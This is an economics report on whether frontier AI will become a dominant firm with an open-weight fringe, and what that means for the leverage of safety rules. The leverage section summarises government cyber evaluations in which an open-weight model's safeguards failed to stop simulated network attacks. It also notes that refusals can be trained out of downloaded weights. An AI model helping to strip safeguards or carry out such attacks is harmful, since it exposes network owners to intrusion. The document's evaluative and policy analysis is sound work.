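# Will Frontier AI Settle into a Dominant Firm with a Fringe, and What Would That Mean for Oversight?

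## The question and the four market structures to compare

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, analyse documents and hold a conversation. A few companies sell access to the strongest models, and a larger number publish somewhat weaker ones that anyone may download. Economists have a standard model for markets that look roughly like this, called a dominant firm with a fringe. One large firm sets the price, knowing how its smaller rivals will respond, and the rivals sell as much as is profitable at that price. Whether frontier AI will settle into this pattern matters for profits and also for safety, because a government that wants to test or restrain dangerous models has to know how many developers matter and whether the others can undo its work.

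In late 2026 the strongest models on sale come from American companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among models of this kind on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis builds from many separate evaluations.

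The best downloadable models are mostly Chinese. In November, nine Chinese developers held the top twelve places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*: Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, InclusionAI, Xiaomi, Alibaba, StepFun and MiniMax. Amazon joined them near the top on 1 December with Ergo, which Raschka ranks first among American downloadable models. The French company Mistral also publishes large models.

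### Weights, hosts and distillation

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computer chips can run the model.

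The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, and every request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach conditions to use. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, for example, that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence. A release is also permanent. Even if a website deletes its copy, Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the copies people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

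The terms "open" and "closed" describe models, and a company may have both kinds. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat openness as a matter of degree and as a business decision that a developer can revise. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but released Muse Spark in 2026 without publishing its weights. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed and has also published two open-weight ones. When comparing companies' positions in the market, what matters is how each releases its strongest model.

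Most users of open-weight models never download anything. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and a few related numbers), far too many for an ordinary computer, so cloud companies called third-party hosts download the file, run it in their own data centres and charge by the amount of text processed. Artificial Analysis lists more than fifteen sellers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including Moonshot itself. Alibaba also publishes its Qwen models and charges customers for running them. A host pays for chips and electricity but not for the training, and the developer may earn nothing from what the host sells.

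Distillation means training a model to reproduce the answers that another, usually stronger, model gives to a large number of questions. It matters for market structure because a company that sells its model's answers also gives rivals material they can train on, and a better model produces better training material.

### The dominant firm and its fringe

In a market with a dominant firm and a competitive fringe, one producer is large enough to move the market price by itself, while many others are each too small to do so. Each small producer in the fringe sells as much as it profitably can at the going price. The dominant firm can work out how much the fringe would sell at each price it might choose, and therefore how much buyers would still want from it. This remainder is its residual demand, and the dominant firm chooses the price that earns it the most from that demand.

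If the dominant firm sets a high price, it earns more on each sale, but the fringe firms find it worthwhile to sell more. If it sets a low price, the fringe stays small, but the dominant firm earns less on each sale. The fringe firms together therefore limit what the dominant firm can charge, even though none of them has any market power alone.

Open-weight models look like a fringe mainly because of hosting. When more than a dozen companies can sell the same model, none can charge much more than it costs to run, since customers would switch to another host. This keeps prices low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the cost of running several models through a long simulated network attack. One run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 got just as far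 for an estimated $46. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did less well, but its run cost $1.19.

In the textbook model, the fringe sells the same product as the dominant firm. That fits AI only loosely, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones, by three to seven months in the estimates since October 2025 collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Buyers are choosing between the newest model and a cheaper one that is roughly a generation behind, and for plenty of work the cheaper one is the better choice. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared using frontier models for everyday jobs to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and put the saving from cheaper models at up to fifty times.

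### Four ways the market could settle

| Structure | What it is | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant firm with a fringe | One developer sets the price. Every other developer, closed or open-weight, takes that price and sells what pays at it. | One developer keeps most of the spending through several rounds of rival releases. Others follow its price changes, and no single rival's price cut moves it. |
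| A leading group with a fringe | Two or more large developers together stand where the model puts one dominant firm, whether or not they coordinate. | The same few companies keep most of the spending while the order among them changes, and each one's prices respond to the others'. |
| Parity | Open-weight models match the best closed models at the same time. | The lag stays near zero across many skills, and closed developers can charge no more than hosts charge for an equal model. |
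| Separate national markets with a leader in each | Buyers in each country or bloc buy mainly from domestic developers, and one developer leads in each market. | Shares differ sharply across borders for models of similar quality and price, and a price cut in one market leaves prices in the other alone. |

A company can have the best model without being dominant. Anthropic led the ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September and Raschka's comparison in December, but that would fit a close race with OpenAI as well as it would fit a single dominant firm. The two cases differ in how Anthropic sets its prices. A dominant firm has to consider only the fringe as a whole, whereas a member of a leading group has to guess what one particular competitor will do next. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) already uses the term "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly",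 which describes a leading group.

It is less clear how many companies belong to that group. In the September ranking, Meta came third, followed by SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. By late November, Gul counted Google among the three companies that matter at the frontier. If a developer can fall behind two Chinese open-weight laboratories and return to the leading group within a quarter, rankings are a poor guide to who belongs in it, and shares of spending over a year or more are probably a better one. The members' behaviour matters as much as their number. Three companies that keep undercutting one another can push prices close to cost, while three that hold back, even without any agreement, may charge nearly what a single dominant firm would.

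Parity is the outcome that investors in closed developers fear. Cloutier and colleagues describe the worry that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, models will become a commodity and the leaders' profit margins will collapse. Parity is also the easiest of the four structures to announce too early. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that it rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Within days, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Kimi K3 reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. A model can match the leaders on popular benchmarks and still lag far behind in the skill that worries a government most, which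 is why parity in the table requires a lag near zero across many skills.

Separate national markets would need a barrier that keeps buyers at home, such as a ban, a security rule or distrust. Buyers are mixing American and Chinese models, even though the sellers are split, as the Axios headline describes, between American closed models and Chinese open-weight ones. The chief executive of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models, within a year of their first release, carried nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Hosting weakens the barrier further, since an American company can buy a Chinese model from an American host without dealing with a Chinese firm.

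Gul's main point is that China has no obvious leader. Dozens of companies there build competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, and they compete with one another as fiercely as with anyone abroad. If the border did close, the Chinese side might look more like a fringe without a dominant firm.

Market structure could also differ by type of work. Firms could reach rough parity on routine office tasks while a leading group keeps the hardest programming and research.

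### Leverage

In this report, leverage means how much a rule or test applied to some developers changes the risk to the whole world. A rule can make the three companies it binds much safer but have little leverage if a fourth company can still create the danger the rule was meant to reduce.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all submit their newest models to a test of whether an intruder could use them to break into a company's network, and all three pass because their safeguards block every attempt. A fourth developer then publishes the weights of a model capable of the break-in. The three results are accurate but provide little information about the fourth model. The intruder downloads it and runs it on rented machines where nobody is monitoring. If the developer trained it to refuse such requests, the intruder can often remove the refusals with further training, as AISI notes.

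Kimi K3 came close to being that fourth model. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot then published the weights. The American models in the same test were much stronger, and the best of them finished the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, but the agencies had switched off the safeguards used in the public versions. The simulated network had no defenders, so none of these figures directly estimates how often a real attack would succeed.

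A safeguard on the leading American models denies an attacker who already has Kimi K3 only what those models can do beyond Kimi K3. In July 2026 that was still a lot. In a set of 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the strongest American models managed to run code of their own choosing in 20 on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A rule on the leaders loses leverage with each stronger open-weight release and regains it when the leaders move ahead.

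The same rule would do very different amounts of good under the four structures. With one dominant firm well ahead of its fringe, safeguards at a single company cover abilities that nobody else offers. With a leading group, the rule is almost as effective if it covers every member, but much less so if one stays out. Under parity, a rule that binds only closed developers does almost nothing to prevent misuse, though it could still reduce accidents inside their laboratories. In separate national markets, each government can regulate its own leading firm but depends on other governments to regulate theirs.

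A covered developer is one large enough, by computing power or revenue, for an existing safety law to bind it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation, and reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A company that gives its weights away could pass the computing threshold but remain far below the revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act also covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 replaced that wording with California's.

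## How a dominant firm sets its price against a fringe

The theory of a large seller surrounded by small ones is more than a century old. *The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model* (Schenzler, Siegfried and Thweatt, 1992) traces it to a seminar that Karl Forchheimer gave in 1906, two years before his article on "incomplete monopoly" appeared. Forchheimer proposed that the large firm should treat its residual demand as a monopolist would treat the whole market. Heinrich von Stackelberg completed the mathematics in 1934, though for a market with only two sellers and no stable outcome. George Stigler brought back the small, price-taking rivals in 1940, and textbooks have used his version since. *Leader, Or Just Dominant?* (von der Fehr, 2010) reports that Ragnar Frisch had been teaching nearly the same model in Oslo since 1932–33, but only his students saw the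 lecture notes.

### Finding the price

A dominant firm first works out the fringe's supply, which is the total that all the small firms would sell at each price. Each small firm expands its output until the cost of making one more unit, called marginal cost, has risen to the price. The fringe's supply rises with the price because small firms have limited capacity, so each additional unit costs more to make.

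Suppose that at a price of P dollars buyers want 100 − P units and the fringe sells P − 20. The dominant firm can make as many units as it likes at $20 each. Its residual demand is what buyers want minus what the fringe sells:

(100 − P) − (P − 20) = 120 − 2P

| Price | Buyers want | Fringe sells | Left for the dominant firm | Dominant firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80 | 0 | 80 | $0 |
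| $30 | 70 | 10 | 60 | $600 |
| $40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | $800 |
| $50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | $600 |
| $60 | 40 | 40 | 0 | $0 |

The dominant firm's best price is $40. The general way to find it is to use marginal revenue, the extra income from selling one more unit after allowing for the lower price on all the others. If the dominant firm sells Q units, its residual demand is P = 60 − Q/2, so its revenue is 60Q − Q²/2 and its marginal revenue is 60 − Q. The firm should expand until marginal revenue falls to its marginal cost of $20, at Q = 40. The price is then $40, and the fringe sells 20 units.

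With no fringe, the dominant firm would face the whole market, where P = 100 − Q and marginal revenue is 100 − 2Q. Setting marginal revenue equal to the firm's marginal cost of $20 again gives 40 units, but at a price of $60. The firm sells the same amount with or without the fringe only because the fringe's cheapest unit happens to cost $20 too. The fringe makes a price of $60 impossible because it would supply every buyer by itself at that price. As a result, the dominant firm's profit falls from $1,600 to $800.

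Buyers still pay twice the dominant firm's cost of making a unit. Some of the production is also inefficient, because the fringe's last unit costs $40 to make and the dominant firm could have made it for $20. In von der Fehr's version of the model, too, the fringe's marginal cost always ends up above the dominant firm's.

### The price umbrella

The fringe in the example would sell nothing at $20. At $40 it sells 20 units and earns $200, because the dominant firm sells only 40 units when it could profitably have sold more at a slightly lower price. Economists say that the dominant firm holds a price umbrella over its rivals, who get the higher price without giving up any sales to maintain it.

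Share prices can be used to test for a price umbrella. *The Dominant Firm and the Inverted Umbrella* (Stigler, 1965) argued that J. P. Morgan and his partners formed the United States Steel Corporation in 1901 to gain monopoly power. *Merger for Monopoly* (Reback, 2007) tested this with weekly share prices from the ten weeks in which news of the merger came out. If the merger had simply made steelmaking more efficient, rivals' shares should have fallen because those firms now faced a stronger competitor. Instead, the rivals' shares gained 23.8% beyond what the market's general movement would predict, while shares in the merging companies gained 16.6%.

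The rise in the rivals' shares is good evidence that investors expected higher steel prices. The evidence that rivals did better than the merging companies is weaker, because the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance, and because Carnegie Steel, the largest of the merging companies, had no publicly traded shares.

### How much market power the leader keeps

The Lerner index, the usual measure of market power, is price minus marginal cost, divided by price. It is 0 when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 when marginal cost is a tiny part of the price. In the example it is (40 − 20)/40 = 0.5.

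Elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. When a firm charges its most profitable price, its Lerner index equals 1 divided by the elasticity of the demand the firm itself faces. If customers leave quickly when the price goes up, the most profitable markup is small.

A dominant firm loses sales in two ways when it raises its price by 1%. Buyers cut their purchases by e percent, where e is the elasticity of demand in the whole market. The fringe also increases its output by f percent, where f is the elasticity of fringe supply. If the dominant firm's share of sales is s, the fringe's share is 1 − s, and the two losses together come to e + (1 − s)f percent of the whole market. The dominant firm makes only a fraction s of the market's sales, so as a percentage of its own sales the loss is (e + (1 − s)f)/s. Dividing 1 by that gives

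L = s / (e + (1 − s)f)

Thomas Saving worked this out in 1970, and William Landes and Richard Posner popularized it in 1981 (Weisman 2011, *Effective Market Shares and Antitrust*). In the example, a 1% price rise is 40 cents. It reduces the 60 units that buyers want by 0.4, so e is 2/3, and increases the fringe's 20 units by 0.4, so f is 2. The dominant firm's share is 2/3, so the formula gives (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/3 × 2) = 0.5, the same as before.

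The formula also shows why market share can be a poor guide to market power, since a large firm has very little control over its price when its rivals can easily expand. If the firm's share stays at two-thirds and demand is unchanged, but the fringe expands ten times as readily, so that f is 20, the Lerner index drops to about 0.09. A firm with costs of $20 can then charge only $22.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and the marketplace OpenRouter, and reports preliminary short-run price elasticities of demand for AI just above one. If that held for the market as a whole, a leader with two-thirds of sales would have an index of 0.4 when f is 2 and 0.09 when f is 20. The index depends much more on the fringe's ability to expand than on the exact elasticity of demand.

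All three quantities on the right-hand side of the formula change with the price, so the formula describes the market at the price the leader has already chosen. It is not enough by itself to predict what the leader would charge if, say, a safety rule raised its costs.

### Who moves first

Stigler's dominant firm sets a price and then "sells the remainder after the minor firms have sold all they wish". Von der Fehr objects that the firm would then want to change its price. Once the fringe in the example has committed to 20 units, the dominant firm faces a demand of 80 − P. Its best price rises from $40 to $50, at which it sells 30 units and makes $900. The $40 price lasts only if the firm can commit to it, or if the fringe can respond before the firm can profit from a change.

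In von der Fehr's alternative, all firms choose output simultaneously, each taking the others' output as given. In the example, the dominant firm and the fringe then sell about 27 units each, at a price of about $47. Buyers pay more than in the standard model, and the dominant firm earns less, about $711, because it can no longer use a low price to discourage its rivals from producing.

The standard version suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building a factory, and the alternative suits prices that a company can revise at will. AI developers make both kinds of decision. They can change their prices overnight but order data centres years ahead, so a developer can commit to selling a lot at low prices more convincingly by building data centres than by announcing a price.

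### A high price today costs sales tomorrow

So far the fringe has had a fixed supply curve, but in practice high prices attract investment and the fringe grows. According to *A Dynamic Limit Pricing Model of the Firm* (Caputo, 2012), early work on this problem mostly gave the dominant firm two extreme options. It could maximize its current profit and lose market share over time, or it could set the limit price, which is just low enough to keep newcomers out.

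Gaskins (1971), in *Dynamic limit pricing*, looked for the best path between them. His equation for the fringe is

dx/dt = K × (P − P̄)

Here x is the fringe's output, P is the price today, P̄ is the limit price, and K measures how fast the fringe responds. The fringe grows when the price is above P̄ and shrinks when the price is below it. In the model, the limit price equals the fringe's average cost (Berck and Perloff, 1987, *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe*).

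In an example of this trade-off, demand is still 100 − P and the dominant firm's cost is still $20, but the fringe starts with 20 units of output and can change that amount only gradually. The limit price is $30 and K is 0.2, so each dollar of price above $30 adds a fifth of a unit to the fringe's output each year. The dominant firm discounts future profit at 10% a year.

| Dominant firm's policy | Price at the start | Yearly profit at the start | Its sales in the long run | Yearly profit in the long run | Value today of all profits |
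|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the highest profit now | $50 | $900 | 10 | $100 | $4,330 |
| Charge the limit price throughout | $30 | $500 | 50 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Follow Gaskins's best path | $36 | $709 | 30 | $300 | $5,380 |

All three policies end at a price of $30. For almost five years, the greedy firm earns more than the $500 a year it would have made by charging the limit price from the start, and then it earns less. On Gaskins's path, the firm starts with a moderately high price and lowers it gradually while the fringe doubles from 20 units to 40. Its yearly profits end up lower than under strict limit pricing, but it earns more early on, when the money is worth more.

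The dominant firm's long-run sales in this setting are (P̄ − c) × (b + K/r), where c is its own cost, b is the number of units buyers drop for each extra dollar, and r is the discount rate. The figures above give 10 × (1 + 0.2/0.1) = 30. The first bracket is the dominant firm's cost advantage over the fringe. If that advantage is zero, long-run sales are zero, however large the firm was at the start. Such a firm can make a good deal of money while its sales shrink, but it cannot stay dominant through pricing alone.

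### What stops the decline

Worcester's *Why "Dominant Firms" Decline* (1957) examined why large firms lose their position. In *Standards for Dominant Firm Conduct* (1985), Schmalensee concludes from the work of Worcester and Gaskins that only long-lived advantages over rivals can keep competitors out, and that size alone is not such an advantage.

Schmalensee distinguishes operating advantages from timing advantages, which he calls strategic. A firm with an operating advantage has lower costs or a better product than any newcomer could achieve, perhaps because of a patent or trade secret. It keeps that advantage after rivals enter, until the patent expires or the knowledge spreads. A firm with a timing advantage made large, irreversible investments before anyone else. A newcomer could buy the same equipment or build the same reputation, but only on worse terms, perhaps because the market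 is too small for another plant of efficient size. If the newcomer enters anyway, the timing advantage does not help the older firm compete against it.

A closed developer has some of each. Its secret weights and training methods make its product better, but distillation and departing staff spread what it knows. Its data centres and established customers are timing advantages. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms now use several models but most still concentrate their use on one, which could somewhat protect an early seller if switching is inconvenient.

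If a dominant firm has no lasting advantage, the theory predicts that it will decline but not how fast. Schmalensee estimates from US Steel's loss of market share that such dominance halves in about 37 years, assuming US Steel had no lasting advantage. A government could easily have mistaken a firm declining that slowly for a permanent monopolist. Leadership in AI has changed faster so far, and Demirer and colleagues report frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers.

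Gaskins's fringe firms also assume that today's price will last. Berck and Perloff kept the rest of the model but let the small firms foresee the whole future path of prices. A dominant firm with lower costs then drives them all out by committing to a period of prices below the limit price, though never below its own cost. Once they have gone, it raises the price to the limit. Small firms that foresee this have less reason to enter.

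In Berck and Perloff's numerical example, the dominant firm's profits are worth $9,472 when the fringe can foresee prices and $7,354 when it cannot, so the firm earns more by publishing its plans. Buyers lose more from this than the firms gain. The result depends on the firm being able to commit to a price path at the start. It is hard to imagine a developer doing so when it does not know what its next model will cost to run.

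### Where AI strains the model

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence, yet customers kept buying both. If the models were as interchangeable as the textbook product, nobody would pay more for the closed ones. They also found that no single model dominates every use. Some of the difference between products lies outside the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) locates the competitive pressure mainly in the model itself, which is one layer in a larger bundle of services. A company may be paying for software, support and a trusted supplier as well as for the model's answers.

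When products differ, the leader can do better by charging more than one price. In the model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, customers who value AI least move to the cheap open alternative, while those who value it most stay with the premium product. The developer's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers. A price cut on a mid-range model would therefore be a sign of pressure from open models, even if the flagship's price did not change.

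The model also has only one leader, though it can cover a group whose members maximise their joint profit, which Caputo treats as equivalent to a single firm. A group that does not cooperate charges less. Suppose two firms, each with a cost of $20 a unit, face the residual demand of the first example, and each chooses its output taking the other's as given. They sell about 27 units each at about $33, compared with the $40 a single leader would charge. If they undercut each other's prices instead, the price can fall to $20. The fringe gets a smaller price umbrella in either case, and none at $20.

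The assumption that rivals have limited capacity is weakest for models with downloadable weights. To sell more, a host of such a model only has to rent more chips, and new hosts can join at any time. Fradkin (2025), in a talk also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, named DeepInfra, Fireworks, Cerebras and Groq among the hosts that had entered the market to serve open models. Supply is still limited because all the hosts draw on the same world stock of chips, but it can grow much faster than in an industry like steel, where small firms must build their own plants.

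If hosts in the first example could supply any amount at $30, the fringe's supply curve would be flat and $30 would be a ceiling on the leader's price. By charging a few cents less, the leader would sell about 70 units and make a profit of about $700. The hosts would sell almost nothing, yet they would determine the price. Open-weight models could therefore have a tiny market share and still greatly influence what closed developers charge.

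A better model raises the ceiling on the leader's price. If every buyer values the leader's answers at $15 more per unit than the hosts', the leader can charge up to $45. It would then sell 55 units and make $1,375, nearly twice as much as before. A leader facing this kind of fringe has more to gain from staying ahead in quality than from any change in its price. Hosts cannot match its quality by renting more chips and can only wait for someone to train and release a better model.

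## Why training costs leave room for few leaders

A company that wants to offer better answers than the leaders has to train a better model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the costs of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses) into three parts. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large amount of text, is a large fixed cost that the developer pays before the first sale and that does not grow with use. Fine-tuning for a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost, and each answer then costs little. A developer with ten times as many customers can therefore spread the same training cost over ten times the sales.

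Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion of revenue, according to the accounts it published in October when it filed for a stock market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the computing went to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates from the filing that less than a third went to serving customers. That is less than about 18 cents of computing for each dollar of revenue.

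A Lerner index that counted only this computing as marginal cost would exceed 0.8, which looks like enormous market power. Yet *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months, or a profit of $1.6 billion excluding share-based pay and charitable gifts. Much of the markup paid for the next model. If competition pushed the price of answers down to the cost of serving them, no developer could pay for training out of its sales.

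OpenAI had 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to reporting by Ed Zitron that the *Financial Times* verified. These figures are second-hand, taken from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors.

These budgets are growing quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

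Skilled people are also scarce, and Korinek and Vipra point out that these people tend to join the firms that have the chips. Researchers want to work on the newest models alongside people who have built them, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders.

### From cost to concentration

If each generation of models costs several times as much as the last, a market of a given size can support fewer frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. But better models also enlarge the market, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or revenue would grow faster.

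So far revenue has kept up. Anthropic's was about 13.5 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year. But this is one company in an exceptional year, and some of the growth may have come from taking business from rivals. Anthropic has also bet heavily on further growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

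Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip, as the markets for search and social media did. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Some of the same forces are weaker in AI. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins, whereas a social network is useless without other people. But users who are comfortable with one service are still slow to try another.

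But Korinek and Vipra also describe fierce competition. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two answers and pick the better one. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 18 months, and many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra saw something close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to cost.

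Entry on xAI's scale has become much more expensive since then. Matching Anthropic's whole computing budget would have cost a newcomer $433 million in 2023 and would cost close to $40 billion a year at the late 2026 rate.

### Natural oligopoly

An older theory limits the number of leaders even if the market keeps growing. In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) considered products that differ only in quality, so that every buyer would choose the same one at equal prices. They asked how many sellers could charge more than the cost of making one more unit.

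The number of firms that can lead a market depends on how quickly unit cost rises with quality. If better products cost only slightly more to make, every buyer would pick the best one if all products were sold at unit cost. Shaked and Sutton proved that in this case only a limited number of firms can sell above unit cost. The limit depends on buyers' incomes and tastes, not on the size of the market or the cost of entering it.

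Price competition among the best products produces this result. Suppose an answer from the best model costs 2 cents to produce, an answer from an old model costs 1 cent, and every buyer would pay 5 cents more for the better answer. If competition between the top two developers brings their price down to 5 cents, nobody will buy the old model even at 1 cent, so its maker cannot win customers without losing money on each sale.

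The theory still allows any number of firms to sell an identical product at cost, alongside a few firms that sell distinct, better products. Companies that host the same open-weight model fit the first group well.

Shaked and Sutton expected natural oligopolies in industries where better quality comes mainly from research and other fixed spending. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2002) illustrates this with newspapers and restaurants in American metropolitan areas. A better newspaper needs more reporters, whose salaries are the same however many copies it sells, while a better restaurant needs better ingredients and more work for every meal. The average area had about three daily newspapers and more than 470 restaurants. Restaurants also differ in cuisine and location, so the cost of quality probably explains only part of the difference.

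AI resembles both. Training is like paying the newsroom, but larger models, and models that work through a problem at length before answering, use more computing for each answer. The limit on the number of leaders holds only where buyers would still choose the best model if every model sold at its running cost. That seems likely for difficult programming, but most buyers would probably choose a cheaper model for sorting email.

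### Bigger markets, bigger budgets

Shaked and Sutton took each firm's quality as given. In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, Sutton let firms choose how much to spend on quality. A sunk cost is money a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market, such as the cost of a finished training run. Economists call a sunk cost exogenous if the technology fixes the amount and endogenous if firms choose it.

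Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, summarise the model. Buyers spend a total of S, and N identical firms share it equally. Each firm takes in S/N and keeps 1/N of that after its running costs, so it has S/N² to cover its fixed cost. If entering the market costs a fixed amount F, firms keep arriving until S/N² = F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

With an entry cost of $1 billion, a $16 billion market supports four firms and a $100 billion market supports ten.

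Now suppose firms can also pay for quality, and that making a model 1% better adds about 4.5% to its development cost. In the $100 billion market, ten firms each spend $1 billion and earn it back. If one of them improves its model by 1%, it spends an extra $46 million and wins enough business to earn an extra $167 million. The other nine have the same incentive, so budgets rise, and firms that cannot earn theirs back leave. This continues until four firms remain, because a further 1% improvement would then cost slightly more than it brought in.

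| Yearly spending by buyers | Firms if quality is fixed | Firms if quality is for sale | Each firm's development budget | Quality (basic model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 2 | 2 | $1 billion | 1.0 |
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion | 1.0 |
| $100 billion | 10 | 4 | $6.25 billion | 1.5 |
| $400 billion | 20 | 4 | $25 billion | 2.0 |

Once the market passes $16 billion, further growth raises budgets, but the number of firms stays at four. That number depends on how much a 1% improvement in quality adds to the budget. If it added 1%, there would be room for two firms, and if it added 6.4%, there would be room for five. Nobody can look up that percentage for AI, because there is no agreed unit of quality.

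This concentration can still be good for buyers. In the $100 billion market, four sellers charge more than ten would, but their models are so much better that buyers get about 25% more quality per dollar. Ford and Stern found a similar gain in their example, although the number of firms there slowly fell as the market grew.

Robinson and Chiang (1996) tested Sutton's theory across many industries and found support for most of it. Where firms compete through advertising or research, minimum concentration is higher and falls more slowly as the market grows.

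### The case for many suppliers

The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, which is how 14 companies could pass GPT-4 within a year or so of its release. In Sutton's model, this does not help a latecomer as long as buyers keep moving up to the newest AI model. If most buyers decide that last year's AI model is good enough, extra spending on quality stops winning customers, and the number of suppliers can grow with the market again. The assumption that buyers will keep upgrading is probably the weakest point in the argument for a few leaders, since demand for better models could level off in some kinds of work long before others.

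Customers also seem willing to leave. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by its recent standards. He blames a weak period for its models relative to OpenAI's, and also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible summer lull. This is not a mass departure, but it does suggest that a developer's sales depend on how good its latest model is.

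Easy switching makes it hard for any one company to stay on top, but it could also leave the market with few leaders at a time. The firm in the example earned its extra $167 million because customers moved to a slightly better model. If they had stayed with their existing provider out of habit, the firm would have had less reason to spend, budgets would have stayed lower, and more firms could have survived.

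### Advantages outside the model

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, also expect a concentrated market, but for different reasons. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep rivals out for long, and note that Google, Amazon and Meta built their main businesses on technology that competitors understood well. They argue that the lasting advantage comes from complementary assets, the things besides the invention itself that a company needs to profit from it.

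They list six for AI:

- computing infrastructure
- the ability to run models for customers at scale
- safety and governance procedures
- influence over the benchmarks by which people judge models
- large stocks of private training data
- the improvements that come from watching users

Established companies can limit access to these assets, so Azoulay and colleagues expect most newcomers to build applications on the leaders' models, much as small developers write apps for phones that Apple and Google control.

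The 2026 accounts partly fit this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic for customers, yet their cloud marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's sales, according to Nolan. In the OpenAI accounts that capefearadvisors cites, close to half of 2025 costs went to Microsoft. But Anthropic and OpenAI began as newcomers and reached the front by renting the computing they lacked. Owning such assets may better predict who collects the profits than who trains the best model.

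Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant that would give its models away to hurt its rivals, and they had Meta in mind. Meta has since kept its newest model closed, and Chinese developers have supplied open models in its place.

Data is the asset whose value is hardest to judge. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) distinguishes the market for training data, from which a model learns, from the market for input data, which a model needs to answer a particular question. A hospital's past records could serve as training data, and a current patient's chart as input data. A third market is for the predictions that models make.

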